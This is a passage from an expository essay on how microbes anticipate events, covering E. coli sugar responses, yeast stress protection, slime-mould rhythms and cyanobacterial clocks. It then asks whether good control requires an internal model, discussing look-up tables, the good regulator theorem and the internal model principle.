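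In the gut, *E. coli* encounters lactose, the sugar in milk, an estimated three hours before maltose. The researchers attached the gene for a fluorescent protein to the DNA switches that control the genes for each sugar, so that cells glowed more brightly when a switch was more active. Lactose partly activated the maltose switches. Mitchell's doctoral thesis on this work, *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning* (2009), reports an average rise of 0.37 on a scale where 1 is full activity. Maltose had no effect on the lactose genes.

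A one-way link could still be crosstalk, an accidental effect of one pathway on another. Mitchell therefore set three criteria for calling such a response an adaptation to the order of events:

- Meeting the early stimulus first improves growth or survival under the late one, but the reverse order does not help.
- Only the stimulus that came first in the organism's natural history has this effect, and unrelated ones do not.
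- Preparing has a cost and no benefit while the early stimulus lasts.

To test the first two, Mitchell grew bacteria with lactose for three hours and then moved them to maltose. Two and a half hours later, their population was slightly but significantly larger than that of bacteria that had not been exposed to lactose. Maltose before lactose gave no advantage, and neither did sucrose or galactose before maltose, even though galactose is one of the two simple sugars that make up lactose. But Deans points out that the experiments did not directly measure how much sooner the maltose enzymes became available.

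To test whether preparing for maltose is a disadvantage when it never comes, Mitchell used three populations that had evolved for 500 generations on lactose without maltose. In all three, lactose had much less effect on the maltose genes, although the bacteria still responded to maltose itself and grew on it. He compares this to extinction in Pavlov's dogs, which stopped salivating at a bell after it had rung many times without food. The same change is unlikely to have arisen by chance in three independent populations. But selection may not have acted on it directly, since a mutation that improved growth on lactose could have caused it as a side effect.

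Mitchell also worked out when preparation should evolve. Let p be the chance that the late stimulus follows the early one. The average advantage of a cell that prepares over one that waits is:

advantage = p × (B − C₁) − (1 − p) × C₂

B is the benefit of having the proteins ready, C₁ is the loss from making them early when the late stimulus comes, and C₂ is the loss when it does not. If B is 5, C₁ is 1 and C₂ is 2, preparing gives a net benefit on average whenever p is above one third. The cell doesn't have to estimate p, because a lineage that prepares grows faster than lineages that don't if p has been high enough, and slower otherwise.

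Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022) ran a wider test, with mixed results, in *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*. They took six sugars and a fatty acid that are most abundant in different parts of the intestine, and predicted which of these nutrients should switch on the genes for using which others. The measurements matched 67% of the anticipatory responses they expected. The predictions are uncertain because few studies have measured where these nutrients occur in the gut, and for some nutrients the researchers had to use enzyme activity in place of direct measurements.

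Galactose was the clearest failure. It represses the maltose genes, though it should turn them on, because galactose is plentiful early in the intestine and maltose late. Rai and colleagues exposed the bacteria to a chemical that causes random mutations and looked for mutants in which galactose turned the maltose genes on. They traced the change in three of these mutants to mutations in *crp*, a gene that regulates many others, or in the switch for the maltose regulator *malT*. Repairing these mutations restored the repression.

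The link that had not evolved therefore required only a small genetic change. Rai and colleagues attribute its absence to reduced fitness, because the mutants were 12% to 20% less fit than their parent strain, even when maltose came an hour after galactose. However, the chemical may have caused other harmful mutations in the same bacteria, and an hour is short compared with the three hours that Mitchell used for the gut. The explanation also makes the general hypothesis harder to test, because researchers can count an expected link as evidence for anticipation and attribute a missing one to reduced fitness. They therefore need to measure a link's effect on fitness before predicting whether it will exist.

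### Yeast in wine and fruit

Mitchell applied the same criteria to baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, which people have used to make wine for thousands of years. Fermentation heats the yeast and then exposes it to rising levels of alcohol. When the sugar runs out, the yeast starts to burn the alcohol with oxygen, which causes oxidative stress, damage to the cell from reactive molecules. Mitchell gave yeast a mild dose of one stress, then a severe dose of another, and counted the survivors.

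Protection was always stronger when the stresses came in the order found in winemaking. Mild heat followed by mild alcohol improved survival under severe oxidative stress 58-fold, while osmotic stress, used as a control, improved it only 1.06-fold. Heat also switched on a group of about 300 genes that oxidative stress switches on but osmotic stress does not. Mitchell tested 29 strains that each lacked one of these genes. About 65% were more sensitive than normal yeast to oxidative stress, but none was significantly more sensitive to heat, so heated yeast activates many genes that it does not seem to need against heat.

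Osmotic stress is an imperfect control because grape juice is full of sugar, so yeast in wine meets this stress before any of the others. Under Mitchell's hypothesis, it might therefore be expected to protect against them. In *Natural variation in yeast reveals multiple paths for acquiring higher stress resistance*, Scholes, Stuecker and colleagues (2024) write that yeast entering broken fruit in the wild meets osmotic stress first, then alcohol and then oxidative stress.

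Other experiments suggest that the result depends on the strain and the treatment. *Surprising regulatory plasticity for the conserved HOG pathway*, published in December 2025, compares yeast from an oak tree with a common laboratory strain. Mild salt stress protects the laboratory strain against hydrogen peroxide, a source of oxidative stress, but mild alcohol does not, because the strain makes too little of an enzyme that breaks down the peroxide. In the oak strain, protection by alcohol depends on two regulatory proteins, Msn2 and Msn4, but protection by salt does not. Different cues can therefore trigger the same protective response through partly separate pathways, and a strain can lose one pathway and keep another.

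A rival explanation is that heat raises the level of reactive molecules inside the cell, so that heated yeast is reacting to a stress it already has. *Thoughts on the evolution of Core Environmental Responses in yeasts* rejects this as a complete explanation because it does not hold for *Candida albicans*, a yeast that infects people. Mitchell's deletion strains are also evidence against it, although a test of survival could miss a small benefit under heat.

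*C. albicans* has a different link, suited to its own habitat, in which glucose makes it more resistant to oxidative stress. *Glucose-enhanced oxidative stress resistance* presents this as preparation that improves the yeast's fitness when it spreads through the body. Such responses can look like mistakes in the laboratory. Brunke and Hube (2014), in *Adaptive Prediction As a Strategy in Microbial Infections*, give the example of a microbe that increases its iron uptake while the metal is still plentiful, which makes sense only if such conditions tend to precede a shortage.

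### Preparing for the end of the glucose

Yeast given both glucose and galactose uses the glucose first. Textbooks describe a pause in growth when the glucose runs out, while the cells make the proteins needed to use galactose. Wang, Atolia and colleagues (2015), in *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff*, grew 43 strains on a mixture of the two sugars and found pauses of zero to nine hours. The strains with short pauses began switching on their galactose genes earlier, in some cases about four hours before the glucose ran out, but did not switch them on any faster.

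In a detailed comparison of two yeast strains, BC187 began turning on its galactose genes about three hours before the glucose was gone, and YJM978 almost two hours after. When the two grew together, BC187's early start made it grow 0.17 doublings an hour more slowly than YJM978 just before the glucose ran out. Afterwards it grew 0.38 doublings an hour faster. Across 15 strains, adding galactose to a low level of glucose slowed growth by up to 60%, and the strains with the most active galactose genes slowed down the most.

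To test whether the galactose genes caused both effects, Wang and colleagues modified a laboratory strain so that a hormone that otherwise has no effect on yeast would switch those genes on. With the hormone, the yeast grew more slowly on glucose and did better when the researchers moved it to galactose. This is equivalent to closing the barometer's contact by hand in the heated-room example and seeing the heater turn on.

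In a further experiment, the researchers kept both sugars at constant levels, with as little glucose as a culture has shortly before it runs out. BC187 switched on its galactose genes even though the glucose never ran out. This preparation slowed its growth to 0.51 doublings an hour, compared with 0.62 on the same amount of glucose alone. Across the strains, the activity of these genes in a constant mixture accounted for 77% of the variation in how early they prepared. The simplest explanation is that each strain has a fixed rule that relates the activity of these genes to the current mixture of sugars, and that glucose falls slowly enough for the genes to switch on before it runs out.

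The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* responds to declining food in a similar way. According to *The cognitive cell*, a drop in nutrients is enough to make it start building fruiting bodies, the structures in which it forms spores, and the process stops if nutrients rise again. Biologists long thought that starvation was the trigger.

Because preparation costs growth now and saves time later, there should be a best compromise. Omer, Mazzarisi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary learning of microbial populations in partially predictable environments*, calculated it for microbes that grow until their food runs out and then have to switch to another food. In their model, the winning strain is the one that would use up the food soonest if it grew alone, counting both its initial lag and its growth. Its growth rate is:

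λ = λ\* / (1 + τ × λ\* / ln D)

Here λ\* is the fastest growth rate possible with no preparation, τ is the time scale on which cells adjust to a new food, and D is the factor by which the population grows before the food runs out. If λ\* is 1 per hour and τ is 1 hour, a strain that multiplies 100-fold on each food should evolve to grow at 82% of λ\*. One that multiplies 10-fold should grow at 70%, because it switches more often and gains more from preparing.

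### Evolving a new link

Microbes lose a link more easily than they gain one in the laboratory. Mitchell exposed *E. coli* to maltose and then to either heat or lactose, once a day for 113 days of transfers. None of the populations evolved a detectable link. They adapted in simpler ways, by growing better on the background food and by surviving heat whether or not maltose came first. A 2013 attempt with yeast used two stresses as the cues, which made their effects hard to separate.

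In *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli*, Mahilkar, Venkataraman and colleagues (2022) succeeded with a different pair. Their mathematical model suggested that preparation is most likely to evolve when being unprepared does great harm, so they chose a stress as the later event. They moved three populations every 12 hours between rhamnose, a sugar, and paraquat, a chemical that causes oxidative stress. Ordinary *E. coli* has no known regulatory link between its responses to the two.

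After about 850 generations of alternating exposure to rhamnose and paraquat, all three populations grew better in paraquat if they had first grown with rhamnose. The effect was absent at 300 generations and present in two of the three populations at 600. It did not appear in populations that evolved with only rhamnose or only paraquat. In the alternating populations, rhamnose also partly switched on *soxS*, a gene that starts the defence against oxidative stress. It did not do so in the ancestor or in the other evolved populations.

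The evidence from *soxS* is stronger than that from growth, where some of the differences the researchers marked had p-values as high as 0.15. They also compared rhamnose only with no rhamnose, so another sugar might have had the same effect, and the experiment does not meet Mitchell's second criterion. The mechanism is unknown. Each population had different mutations, several in genes that influence many others, and none in the known regulators of rhamnose use or of *soxS*. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that repeated exposure to one event before another can produce a new link between a cue and a response.

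### Is this an internal model, and is it learning?

Tagkopoulos and colleagues conclude that *E. coli* forms an internal model of its habitat. They describe the bacterium's rapid loss of the link between warmth and low oxygen as associative learning. *Self-organization, Memory and Learning* (2025), a review of memory in physical and living matter, likewise says that anticipation generally requires a model and that the bacterium can forget its response.

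The best support for the term "internal model" is that a cell can store probabilities. In the theory of Omer and colleagues, a cell keeps some proteins in reserve for foods it may meet next. If it starts on a new food with a fraction q of the proteins it will eventually need, its lag is −τ × ln q. Suppose two foods can follow the present one, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the cell would need the same amount of protein for each. Compared with devoting the whole reserve to whichever food comes, splitting it equally adds an average of 0.69τ to the lag, and a split of 95% to 5% adds 0.64τ. The best split, which adds 0.50τ, is 80% to 20%, exactly the probabilities of the two foods. In their simulations, too, evolved allocations reflected the probability of each change, so someone who measured the proteins in such a cell could infer what usually comes next in its habitat.

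This is information about the future, and the cell uses it, but it is less than a world model. The proteins reflect only how often one condition follows another, not what would happen if the cell did something else. Knowing the effects of other actions may be of little use to a swallowed bacterium, since it can do little to change its route through the gut. *E. coli* clearly has a model under Rosen's looser definition, which counts a single chemical link as one.

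The term "associative learning" is harder to defend. In Pavlov's experiments, an individual dog experienced the bell and food together and later responded differently to the bell. In the microbe experiments, the response changed over dozens to hundreds of generations because some lineages grew faster than others. Mitchell's own diagram of the analogy puts "learning" beside the dog and "evolution" beside the microbe. His supervisor, Yitzhak Pilpel, told Weizmann USA's *Exploring the Physical World* that "evolution over many generations replaces conditioned learning, but the end result is similar".

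The results are similar only while the habitat stays the same. If food stops following the bell, the dog's own response fades. In the reversed environment, the bacterial population changed, but nothing suggests that any single bacterium corrected its response after finding oxygen where its ancestors had lost it. Each cell could have kept following the rule it inherited. If so, the cell is like the barometer switch, except that natural selection set its rule, while an engineer chose the pressure at which the switch closes.

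*The cognitive cell* presents the experiments on warmth and oxygen as a test of the view that bacteria merely sense and respond. The experiments do show that a bacterium can change its respiration when the oxygen hasn't changed. But a bacterium that follows a fixed rule linking warmth to low-oxygen genes is still sensing and responding, to warmth instead of oxygen.

A single cell could in principle learn such a rule. Landmann, Holmes and Tikhonov (2021), in *A simple regulatory architecture allows learning the statistical structure*, distinguish learning by evolution from learning by a cell's own physiology, which has to work on much shorter time scales. They show mathematically that a small change to a common form of regulation, in which the product of a chain of reactions slows the chain down, would let a cell learn some statistical features of a changing environment. To test for such learning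 in real bacteria, researchers could divide genetically identical cells into two groups, then expose one to warmth followed by low oxygen and the other to the same events in random order. If the groups then responded differently to warmth alone, before any new mutation had time to spread, the cells would have shown associative learning. Slime moulds are a better-known candidate for this kind of learning within a single cell.

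## Single cells that keep time

*E. coli* switches towards life without oxygen when its surroundings get warmer, but some cells change their behaviour at the right moment without any change around them. This requires an internal process that keeps time. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* appears to pick up a new rhythm within hours. Cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, inherit a clock with a period of about a day.

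### Slowing for a pulse that never comes

The slime mould *Physarum* is a single cell with many nuclei, visible to the naked eye, that crawls about a centimetre an hour. In *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008) let pieces of it crawl along a narrow lane in the dark, at 26°C and 90% humidity, and measured their progress every 10 minutes. After a few hours they gave three 10-minute pulses of cooler, drier air (23°C and 60% humidity) at equal intervals. These conditions slow the slime mould down. After the third pulse, they left the air warm and damp.

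With pulses an hour apart, the average speed of 43 slime moulds fell significantly an hour after the third pulse, when a fourth was due. In a larger set of 121 trials at this interval, 30% of the slime moulds slowed at one of the times when a pulse was due, 20% at two and 10% at three. The other 40% did not slow on schedule. The researchers also tried six other intervals from 30 to 90 minutes, with 19 to 46 trials each. Slime moulds slowed on schedule at every interval, in roughly 40% to 50% of trials overall. The researchers counted a slowing only if the speed reached its minimum exactly when the pulse was due, so they treated a slime mould that slowed a little early or late as a failure.

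The response faded after a few missed pulses, and the speed then fluctuated with no clear rhythm. A single new pulse, given between 7 and 10 hours into the experiment, often restored the response. When the pulse came at 7 hours, 63% of the slime moulds slowed again an hour later, compared with 33% to 40% when it came after that. At two of the times tested, the new pulse fell halfway between the beats of the old rhythm, and the slowing still came an hour after it. The slime mould had apparently kept the length of the interval and restarted its timing from the new pulse.

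One pulse carries no information about an interval, so this looks like recall. But the response returned only after training at 60-minute intervals, not at 40 or 80. Saigusa and colleagues therefore say it is unclear whether *Physarum* can recall a rhythm. They also acknowledge that cycles of 30 to 90 minutes are rare in nature, which they take as a sign that the slime mould has a general ability to learn rhythms. But the response could also be a side effect of chemistry that evolved for something else. The experiment did not test whether slowing down early protects the slime mould from dry air.

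### Storing an interval in many oscillators

An oscillator is anything that repeats a cycle, such as a pendulum or a chemical reaction whose products rise and fall. *Physarum* shows rhythms with periods from a second to a day. Saigusa and colleagues therefore modelled it as a large collection of independent oscillators with many different periods. Each follows this equation:

rate of change of φ = ω + ε × H × sin(2πφ) + noise

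Here φ is the oscillator's phase, its position in its cycle, which runs from 0 to 1. Its natural frequency is ω, H is 1 during a dry pulse and 0 otherwise, and ε is the strength of the pulse's effect. An oscillator favours fast movement at phase 0 and slow movement at phase 0.5. The sine term is positive before 0.5 and negative after it, so a pulse pushes every oscillator towards the slow point. The model then reproduces the experiment in five steps:

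1. Before the first pulse, the oscillators are at random points in their cycles. Their effects cancel, and the slime mould moves at a steady speed.
2. Each pulse pushes them towards the slow point. If the pulses come every 60 minutes, oscillators with a 60-minute period are back at the same point for the next pulse, so the pushes add up. Those with a 45-minute period are a third of a cycle further on, and the next pulse partly scatters them.
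3. An hour after the last pulse, the 60-minute oscillators reach the slow point together, and the slime mould slows down.
4. Oscillators with slightly different periods drift apart. After ten hours, those with periods of 57 and 63 minutes are about half a cycle out of step with the 60-minute ones. The speed looks steady again, although oscillators that share a period are still together.
5. A single new pulse pushes all these groups towards the slow point at once. They line up again, and the slime mould slows an hour later.

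The fourth step shows how a cell could store an interval without showing it in its behaviour. But the model doesn't explain why the response returned only at 60 minutes, because nothing in the equation favours that period. The oscillators are also hypothetical. Saigusa and colleagues did not identify the chemicals involved, and nobody has shifted an oscillator in *Physarum* to see whether the slowing shifts with it.

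In this model, the slime mould slows for much the same reason a swing keeps returning after someone stops pushing it. The swing's position carries information about when the next push would have come, but only because the earlier pushes matched its own rhythm.

### A similar result in another amoeba

When the *Physarum* paper appeared, the microbiologist James Shapiro said that, "if the results stand up", it would add a form of memory to the known abilities of cells (Ball, 2008, *Cellular memory hints at the origins of intelligence*). No other laboratory seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on *Physarum*. The closest study, *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus* (Mueller, Martin and colleagues, 2026), used a different species.

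Mueller and colleagues exposed 21 cells of *Amoeba proteus* to four flashes of blue light, which slows the flow of material inside the cell. The flashes lasted 10 or 20 seconds, with 60 to 100 seconds of darkness between them. When a fifth flash was due but did not come, the median speed of the flow fell from 23.3 to 16.2 micrometres a second, then recovered to 20.5. The speed did not change significantly when the sixth and seventh flashes were due.

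Counted individually, 19 of the 21 cells slowed by more than 20% at the first missing flash. The researchers compared each cell's slowest three seconds in one period with its typical speed in the period before, so even undisturbed cells can appear to slow. In two stretches of recording before any flashes, 5 and 8 cells passed the same threshold, compared with 8 and 11 at the second and third missing flashes. The evidence is therefore good that the cells slowed once but weak that they kept a rhythm, although Mueller and colleagues conclude that about a third of them did so for several minutes. The people measuring the speeds also knew which period they were looking at.

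A cell that slowed at a fixed delay after the last flash would not need to store an interval. The slowing appeared about equally often with short and long dark periods, which counts against a fixed delay, but the researchers had only four to eight cells per dark period, too few to test this statistically. The mechanism is unknown. *Amoeba proteus* has no rhythmic contractions like those of *Physarum*, so Mueller and colleagues suggest looking for oscillations in its internal skeleton. They also mention a rival model based on a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it.

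### Learning within one lifetime

If these cells do store an interval, they acquire a prediction within their own lifetime, which the evolved bacteria in the previous section were not shown to do. Biologists have argued about learning in single cells for more than a century. According to *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021), most came to accept in the early 20th century that a cell can change its response to one repeated stimulus but cannot learn that one stimulus precedes another.

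Habituation, a declining response to a repeated stimulus, has better evidence. *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped single-celled organism, contracts when disturbed but gradually stops responding to a harmless mechanical stimulus. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*, a 2023 review, describes this as a series of jumps between distinct cell states. In 2016, Romain Boisseau and colleagues made the slime mould *Physarum* cross a bridge containing quinine or caffeine, which repel it, to reach food. Over five days it became less reluctant to cross. Slime moulds habituated to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa, so fatigue cannot explain the change.

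But habituation does not require a prediction. In later experiments with salt as the repellent, Aurèle Boussard and colleagues found that *Physarum* absorbed the salt and that this stored salt accounted for the change in its response. Another group found instead that slime moulds avoided salt more after repeated exposure. In either case, a substance left over from past contact can alter the response without representing anything in the future.

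To acquire a prediction like the one *E. coli* inherits, a cell would have to learn that one event follows another. In the 1950s, the psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a platinum wire into a drop of fluid containing *Paramecium*, a swimming single-celled organism. She sometimes baited the wire with bacteria, which *Paramecium* eats. More and more of the cells clung to the wire, even in the last test, when it was clean.

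Critics objected that the bait had left bacteria in the fluid and that the cells were just gathering where the food was. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”*, a 2021 review, describes a replication in which stirring the fluid before the final test eliminated the effect. Stirring would scatter leftover bacteria, but it might also disturb the cells enough to erase anything they had learned. Gelber observed that the effect disappeared in the dark, which suggests that the cells were responding to the sight of the wire, perhaps its reflection or shadow. Gershman and colleagues argue that the old criticisms should be re-examined, partly because they arose when most biologists assumed that single cells could not learn in this way.

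In another experiment, a researcher paired a vibration with an electric shock until *Paramecium* avoided the vibration even without the shock. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* (2008) notes that the experiment did not rule out two simpler effects, associative sensitisation and pseudo-conditioning. A shocked cell might react more strongly to almost any disturbance without having learned that vibration precedes a shock. To distinguish this from learning, a researcher could give a second group the same vibrations and shocks at unrelated times.

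The evidence for *Physarum* is no better. In 2011, Tomohiro Shirakawa and colleagues trained slime moulds by pairing food with cold, which the organism normally avoids, and the trained moulds then moved towards the cold. They may only have become used to the cold, as Shirakawa's group conceded. The experiments do not yet establish that a cell has learned to use one event as a sign of another, though nothing known rules this out in principle, since networks of chemical reactions can in theory carry out any computation.

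### A clock that cells inherit

Cyanobacteria have a circadian clock with a built-in period of about 24 hours, so they do not have to learn the length of a day. The clock is an oscillator built from three proteins, KaiA, KaiB and KaiC. With help from the other two, KaiC gains and loses phosphate groups in a daily cycle, which also runs in a test tube without a cell. Changes between light and darkness adjust the clock's phase, but it keeps running without them, and its period changes little with temperature.

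The clock times much of what the cell does. According to *Cyanobacterial Circadian Clock*, a July 2026 review, the clock raises production of the parts needed for photosynthesis just before dawn. A cell that waited for light before building them would miss some of the light it could have used.

To find out whether accurate timing helps, researchers grew strains of *Synechococcus elongatus* together. Jabbur, Dani and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Adaptive Fitness of Circadian Clocks and their Evolution*, review the experiments. The normal strain's clock ran at about 25 hours in these conditions, and mutations in the clock genes gave other strains periods of about 22 and 30 hours. All the strains grew at about the same rate when alone. When the researchers mixed them in pairs, the result depended on the light:

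| Light cycle | Strain that took over |
|---|---|
| 11 hours of light, 11 of darkness | 22-hour clock |
| 12 hours of light, 12 of darkness | 25-hour clock (normal) |
| 15 hours of light, 15 of darkness | 30-hour clock |
| Constant light | none |

Over many cycles, each light-dark schedule gave the cells the same total amount of light. The mutants also beat the normal strain when the cycle matched their own clocks, so the mutations had not simply made them less healthy. The outcome probably depended on the clock's phase relative to dawn and dusk. Light can make a 30-hour clock follow a 24-hour cycle, but the cell's activities then tend to happen at the wrong time of day.

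A strain with no working clock lost quickly to the normal strain in the 24-hour cycle. A strain whose clock oscillated only weakly lost by a smaller margin, according to Vanderbilt University's *Testing the fitness of biological clocks* (2004). In constant light, the clockless strain grew slightly better than the normal one. The clock therefore helps these bacteria only when there is a cycle to predict.

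In *Mutations in the circadian cycle drive adaptive plasticity in cyanobacteria* (2025), Mendaña, Santos-Merino and colleagues grew the same species in constant bright light for 1,200 generations. The evolved strain lost its daily rhythm and grew about six times faster than its ancestor in those conditions. One mutation removed the rhythm, and adding a second reproduced the fast growth. The experiment is only indirect evidence that a clock slows growth when the cell has no use for it, because the mutations also locked the cell's gene activity into its response to bright light. The evolved strain grew more slowly than its ancestor at the carbon dioxide level of ordinary air.

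If Saigusa and colleagues' model is right, *Physarum* has oscillators with a wide range of periods and the pulses select some of them, so it can pick out any period in that range. A cyanobacterium's genes fix its period, and recent light and darkness set only the phase.

### Short days before cold weather

The same clock appears to help cyanobacteria prepare for winter. The shortest day comes about a month before the coldest air and two months before the coldest water, so short days are a useful warning. Luísa Jabbur, Carl Johnson and colleagues reported in *Bacteria can anticipate the seasons* (2024) that *S. elongatus* responds to short days.

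Researchers kept cells warm for eight days with 8, 12 or 16 hours of light a day, then put them in ice water and measured survival by counting the colonies that grew afterwards. The cells from short days survived up to three times better than the others, according to Quanta Magazine's *Even a Single Bacterial Cell Can Sense the Seasons Changing* (2024). They had changed the fats in their membranes, which keeps the membranes fluid in the cold. *Could photoperiodic responses have evolved before the emergence of circadian clocks?* (Jabbur and Johnson, 2025) compares this change to the one that follows a 10°C drop in temperature.

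The cells need their clock to gain this protection. When the researchers deleted the three clock genes, cells kept in short days survived the ice water no better than cells kept in long ones. Cells under stress often become tougher, but a shortage of light does not explain the protection by itself, because the short-day cells without clock genes received as little light as the normal short-day cells. It is not known whether the clock measures the length of the day or contributes in some other way, and the evidence so far comes from one species.

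This is cue-triggered preparation, but unlike warmth or lactose, day length can't be detected at a single moment, so the cell has to combine what it senses at different times. One short day isn't enough either, because the protection took four to six days to develop. These bacteria can divide every five or six hours, so the cell that survives the cold may be a distant descendant of the one exposed to the first short day. How the information passes from one generation to the next is unknown.

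In principle, a cell could measure day length without an oscillator. Jabbur and Johnson describe an "hourglass" in which dawn starts the buildup of a substance that passes a threshold only if the day is long. An hourglass needs a new dawn to restart it, whereas an oscillator starts its next cycle by itself. If the lights stayed on, only a cell with an oscillator would keep preparing for night.

### Is an oscillator a model?

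Cyanobacteria keep time even without a cycle of light and dark. Mendaña and colleagues moved normal cells from a light-dark cycle into constant light and followed a gene that is usually most active at dusk. Its activity continued to rise and fall with a period of 23.8 hours. In cells with a mutation that disrupts the clock, the rhythm disappeared.

It is therefore reasonable to call the clock a small model of the day. Its phase carries information about when the light will change, and mutations that alter its period shift the cell's activities relative to dawn. It can also be wrong, as it is in constant light. Jabbur and colleagues call it "an internal estimate of external time". A barometer switch has no comparable estimate, because it does nothing until the pressure falls.

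Chrisley's question of whether a state represents the present or the future arises here too. If every day is the same, a phase that marks 22 hours since dawn also marks 2 hours until dawn. These descriptions stop being equivalent when the days change length. *The cyanobacterial circadian clock follows midday in vivo and in vitro* (2017) found that the clock keeps its phase aligned with midday. With 16 hours of light, dawn comes 16 hours after the previous midday, but with 8 hours of light, it comes 20 hours after. The same phase can therefore mark dawn in summer and a point four hours before dawn in winter. "Time since midday" describes the phase better than "time until dawn", and the cell would need separate information about the season to predict when the light will return.

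The clock also fits Rosen's scheme awkwardly, because his model has to run faster than the system it predicts, while a clock runs at the same speed as the day. The clock can be ahead of the next dawn only because dawns repeat, so a process that follows past days can also indicate what comes next. Anticipating synchronisation depends instead on receiving a signal early, and can work even when the signal never repeats.

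A circadian clock tracks one variable and does not represent what the cell does, so it is not a world model. It can time the production of photosynthetic proteins, but it cannot compare making them now with making them later, or predict how much energy either choice would bring. If an object shaded a pond for the first three hours of every morning, the cells might adjust, because the shade would change the light that sets their clocks. But if early production became harmful for a reason that did not affect the light, the clock would keep starting production at the same time.

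## Whether successful control requires a model

A cyanobacterium's clock helps it outgrow rivals, even though the cell doesn't predict the effects of its actions. Many theorists have argued that such cases are exceptions or illusions, because nothing can control a system well without containing some likeness of it. If they are right, an observer could infer from success alone that a controller contains a model. Whether that inference holds depends on how broad the success is and on what counts as a model.

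### Look-up tables and the agent structure problem

The simplest counterexample is a look-up table. Suppose a heating controller receives one reading a minute, either "pressure falling" or "pressure not falling", and uses the last 20 readings to decide whether to run the heater. A table that stores one bit, "on" or "off", for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences takes up about 131 kilobytes. An engineer could fill it by running a simulating controller on every sequence and recording what it does. The table would then always start the heater at the same minute as the simulating controller, without calculating a temperature.

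A lookup table can pass any test with a finite number of possible inputs. If a faster heater is installed, a table written for the old one will keep to the old timing. But the simulating controller also needs some sign of the new delay, and the engineer could add that sign to the table's inputs and write extra rows for it. Success alone therefore cannot prove that any computation takes place between input and action.

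The practical obstacle to using a look-up table is its size, which doubles with each additional binary reading. With 40 readings, the table has about a trillion rows, and with 300 it has more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. A program that calculates its answers doesn't have to grow this way. *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* puts look-up tables at one end of a spectrum because they don't change once they are in use. Idealised agents that model their environment and adapt to it are at the other end.

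John Wentworth, Alex Altair and other researchers ask when a system must be more than a lookup table to perform well. They call this the agent structure problem. Agent structure means a world model, a procedure that plans with it, and some representation of which outcomes are better. In one version of the problem, they consider running a large set of programs in many environments and discarding those that perform badly or have too long a description. They then ask whether the remaining programs must have agent structure. The length limit excludes lookup tables, but it can't be too strict, because ten lines of code may be too short for any good method, including planning.

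Limiting a program's length is not enough if the environments are too similar. In a maze without loops, a program of a few lines can reach the exit without a map by always following the left wall. The environments must therefore vary enough that such shortcuts fail. Ideally, a theorem would give the least agent structure a program could have, given its length, its running time and its shortfall from the best possible performance. The researchers present this as a problem and not yet a conjecture, because they have no agreed way to measure agent structure. Existing theorems avoid this difficulty by dealing only with models, though their definitions of a model differ.

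### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." A regulator, in their sense, responds to the states of a system to keep some outcome steady. They measured success by the outcome's entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as it becomes harder to predict.

Their result is narrower than the title suggests. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the simplest of the regulators that achieve the lowest entropy must be a homomorphic image of the system, which is roughly a coarse copy in which several states of the system may correspond to one state of the copy.

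Suppose a room reaches 20°C if the heater is on high in cold weather, on low in mild weather and off in warm weather. A regulator that always chooses the right setting for the weather reduces the entropy of the room's temperature to zero. If two settings worked equally well in mild weather, a regulator could choose between them at random and the room would still reach 20°C, but the simplest regulator would always use the same one. Its setting is then a fixed function of the weather, and Conant and Ashby count that function as a model of the weather. Richens and colleagues object that this shows only that the policy is deterministic, which they do not consider meaningful evidence of a model.

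Even a policy that never varies can qualify as a model. Suppose a cellar stays at 12°C in any weather as long as its door is shut. The simplest optimal regulator keeps the door shut, so its "model" assigns the same action to every kind of weather, and nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. Measuring success by entropy is also odd, because a room that is always at 5°C has zero entropy, just like one that is always at 20°C.

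Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, tries to repair the theorem by measuring how much information a regulator shares with its world. He compares the record of an outcome with the regulator on and with it off, and finds the length of the shortest program that would produce each record. Good regulation makes the record more regular and so shortens the program, by Δ bits. Let M be the number of bits that someone saves by describing the world and the regulator together instead of separately. Given the regulated record, and assuming that shorter programs are more probable to begin with, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most:

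C × 2^M × 2^(−Δ)

If regulation saves 30 bits and the regulator and its world share only 10, the bound is about a millionth of the constant C. Ruffini concludes that a regulator that achieves a large saving very probably shares a lot of information with its world.

That conclusion is doubtful, because the bound applies to one pair at a time. A machine might make a complicated noise and have an off switch. The switch is a loophole like the cellar door, because a regulator that just holds it down turns a complicated record into a regular one while sharing almost no information with the machine. Any single machine like this is improbable, but the more complicated the noise, the more such machines there are, and together they need not be improbable.

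### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published in 1976. It applies to linear systems, in which doubling every input doubles the response. If a controller completely cancels a class of disturbances in the long run, and still does so when the details of the system vary a little, then it must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances.

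For example, suppose a room loses 2°C an hour through a steady leak. A controller that adds 4°C an hour for each degree below the target cannot hold the room at the target, because it would add no heat there. The room settles half a degree below the target, where the heating balances the leak. Now suppose the controller also keeps a running total of the error and adds heat in proportion to that total. The total grows while the room is too cold and stops changing only when the error is zero. At that point, the heat added in proportion to the total is 2°C an hour, which keeps the room at its target. If the leak gets worse or the heater weakens, the total settles at a new level and the error returns to zero.

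The leak in this example is constant, so the rule that generates it is "no change". When the error is zero, the running total doesn't change either, and in that sense it copies the process behind the leak. If the leak rose and fell smoothly once a day, a running total would not be enough. The controller would need an internal oscillator with a 24-hour period, much like the clock of a cyanobacterium.

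The controller models the disturbance but not the effects of possible actions. It still uses feedback control and doesn't compare alternatives. The principle also applies only to perfect regulation, and according to Ruffini, no equally general version is available for nonlinear systems.

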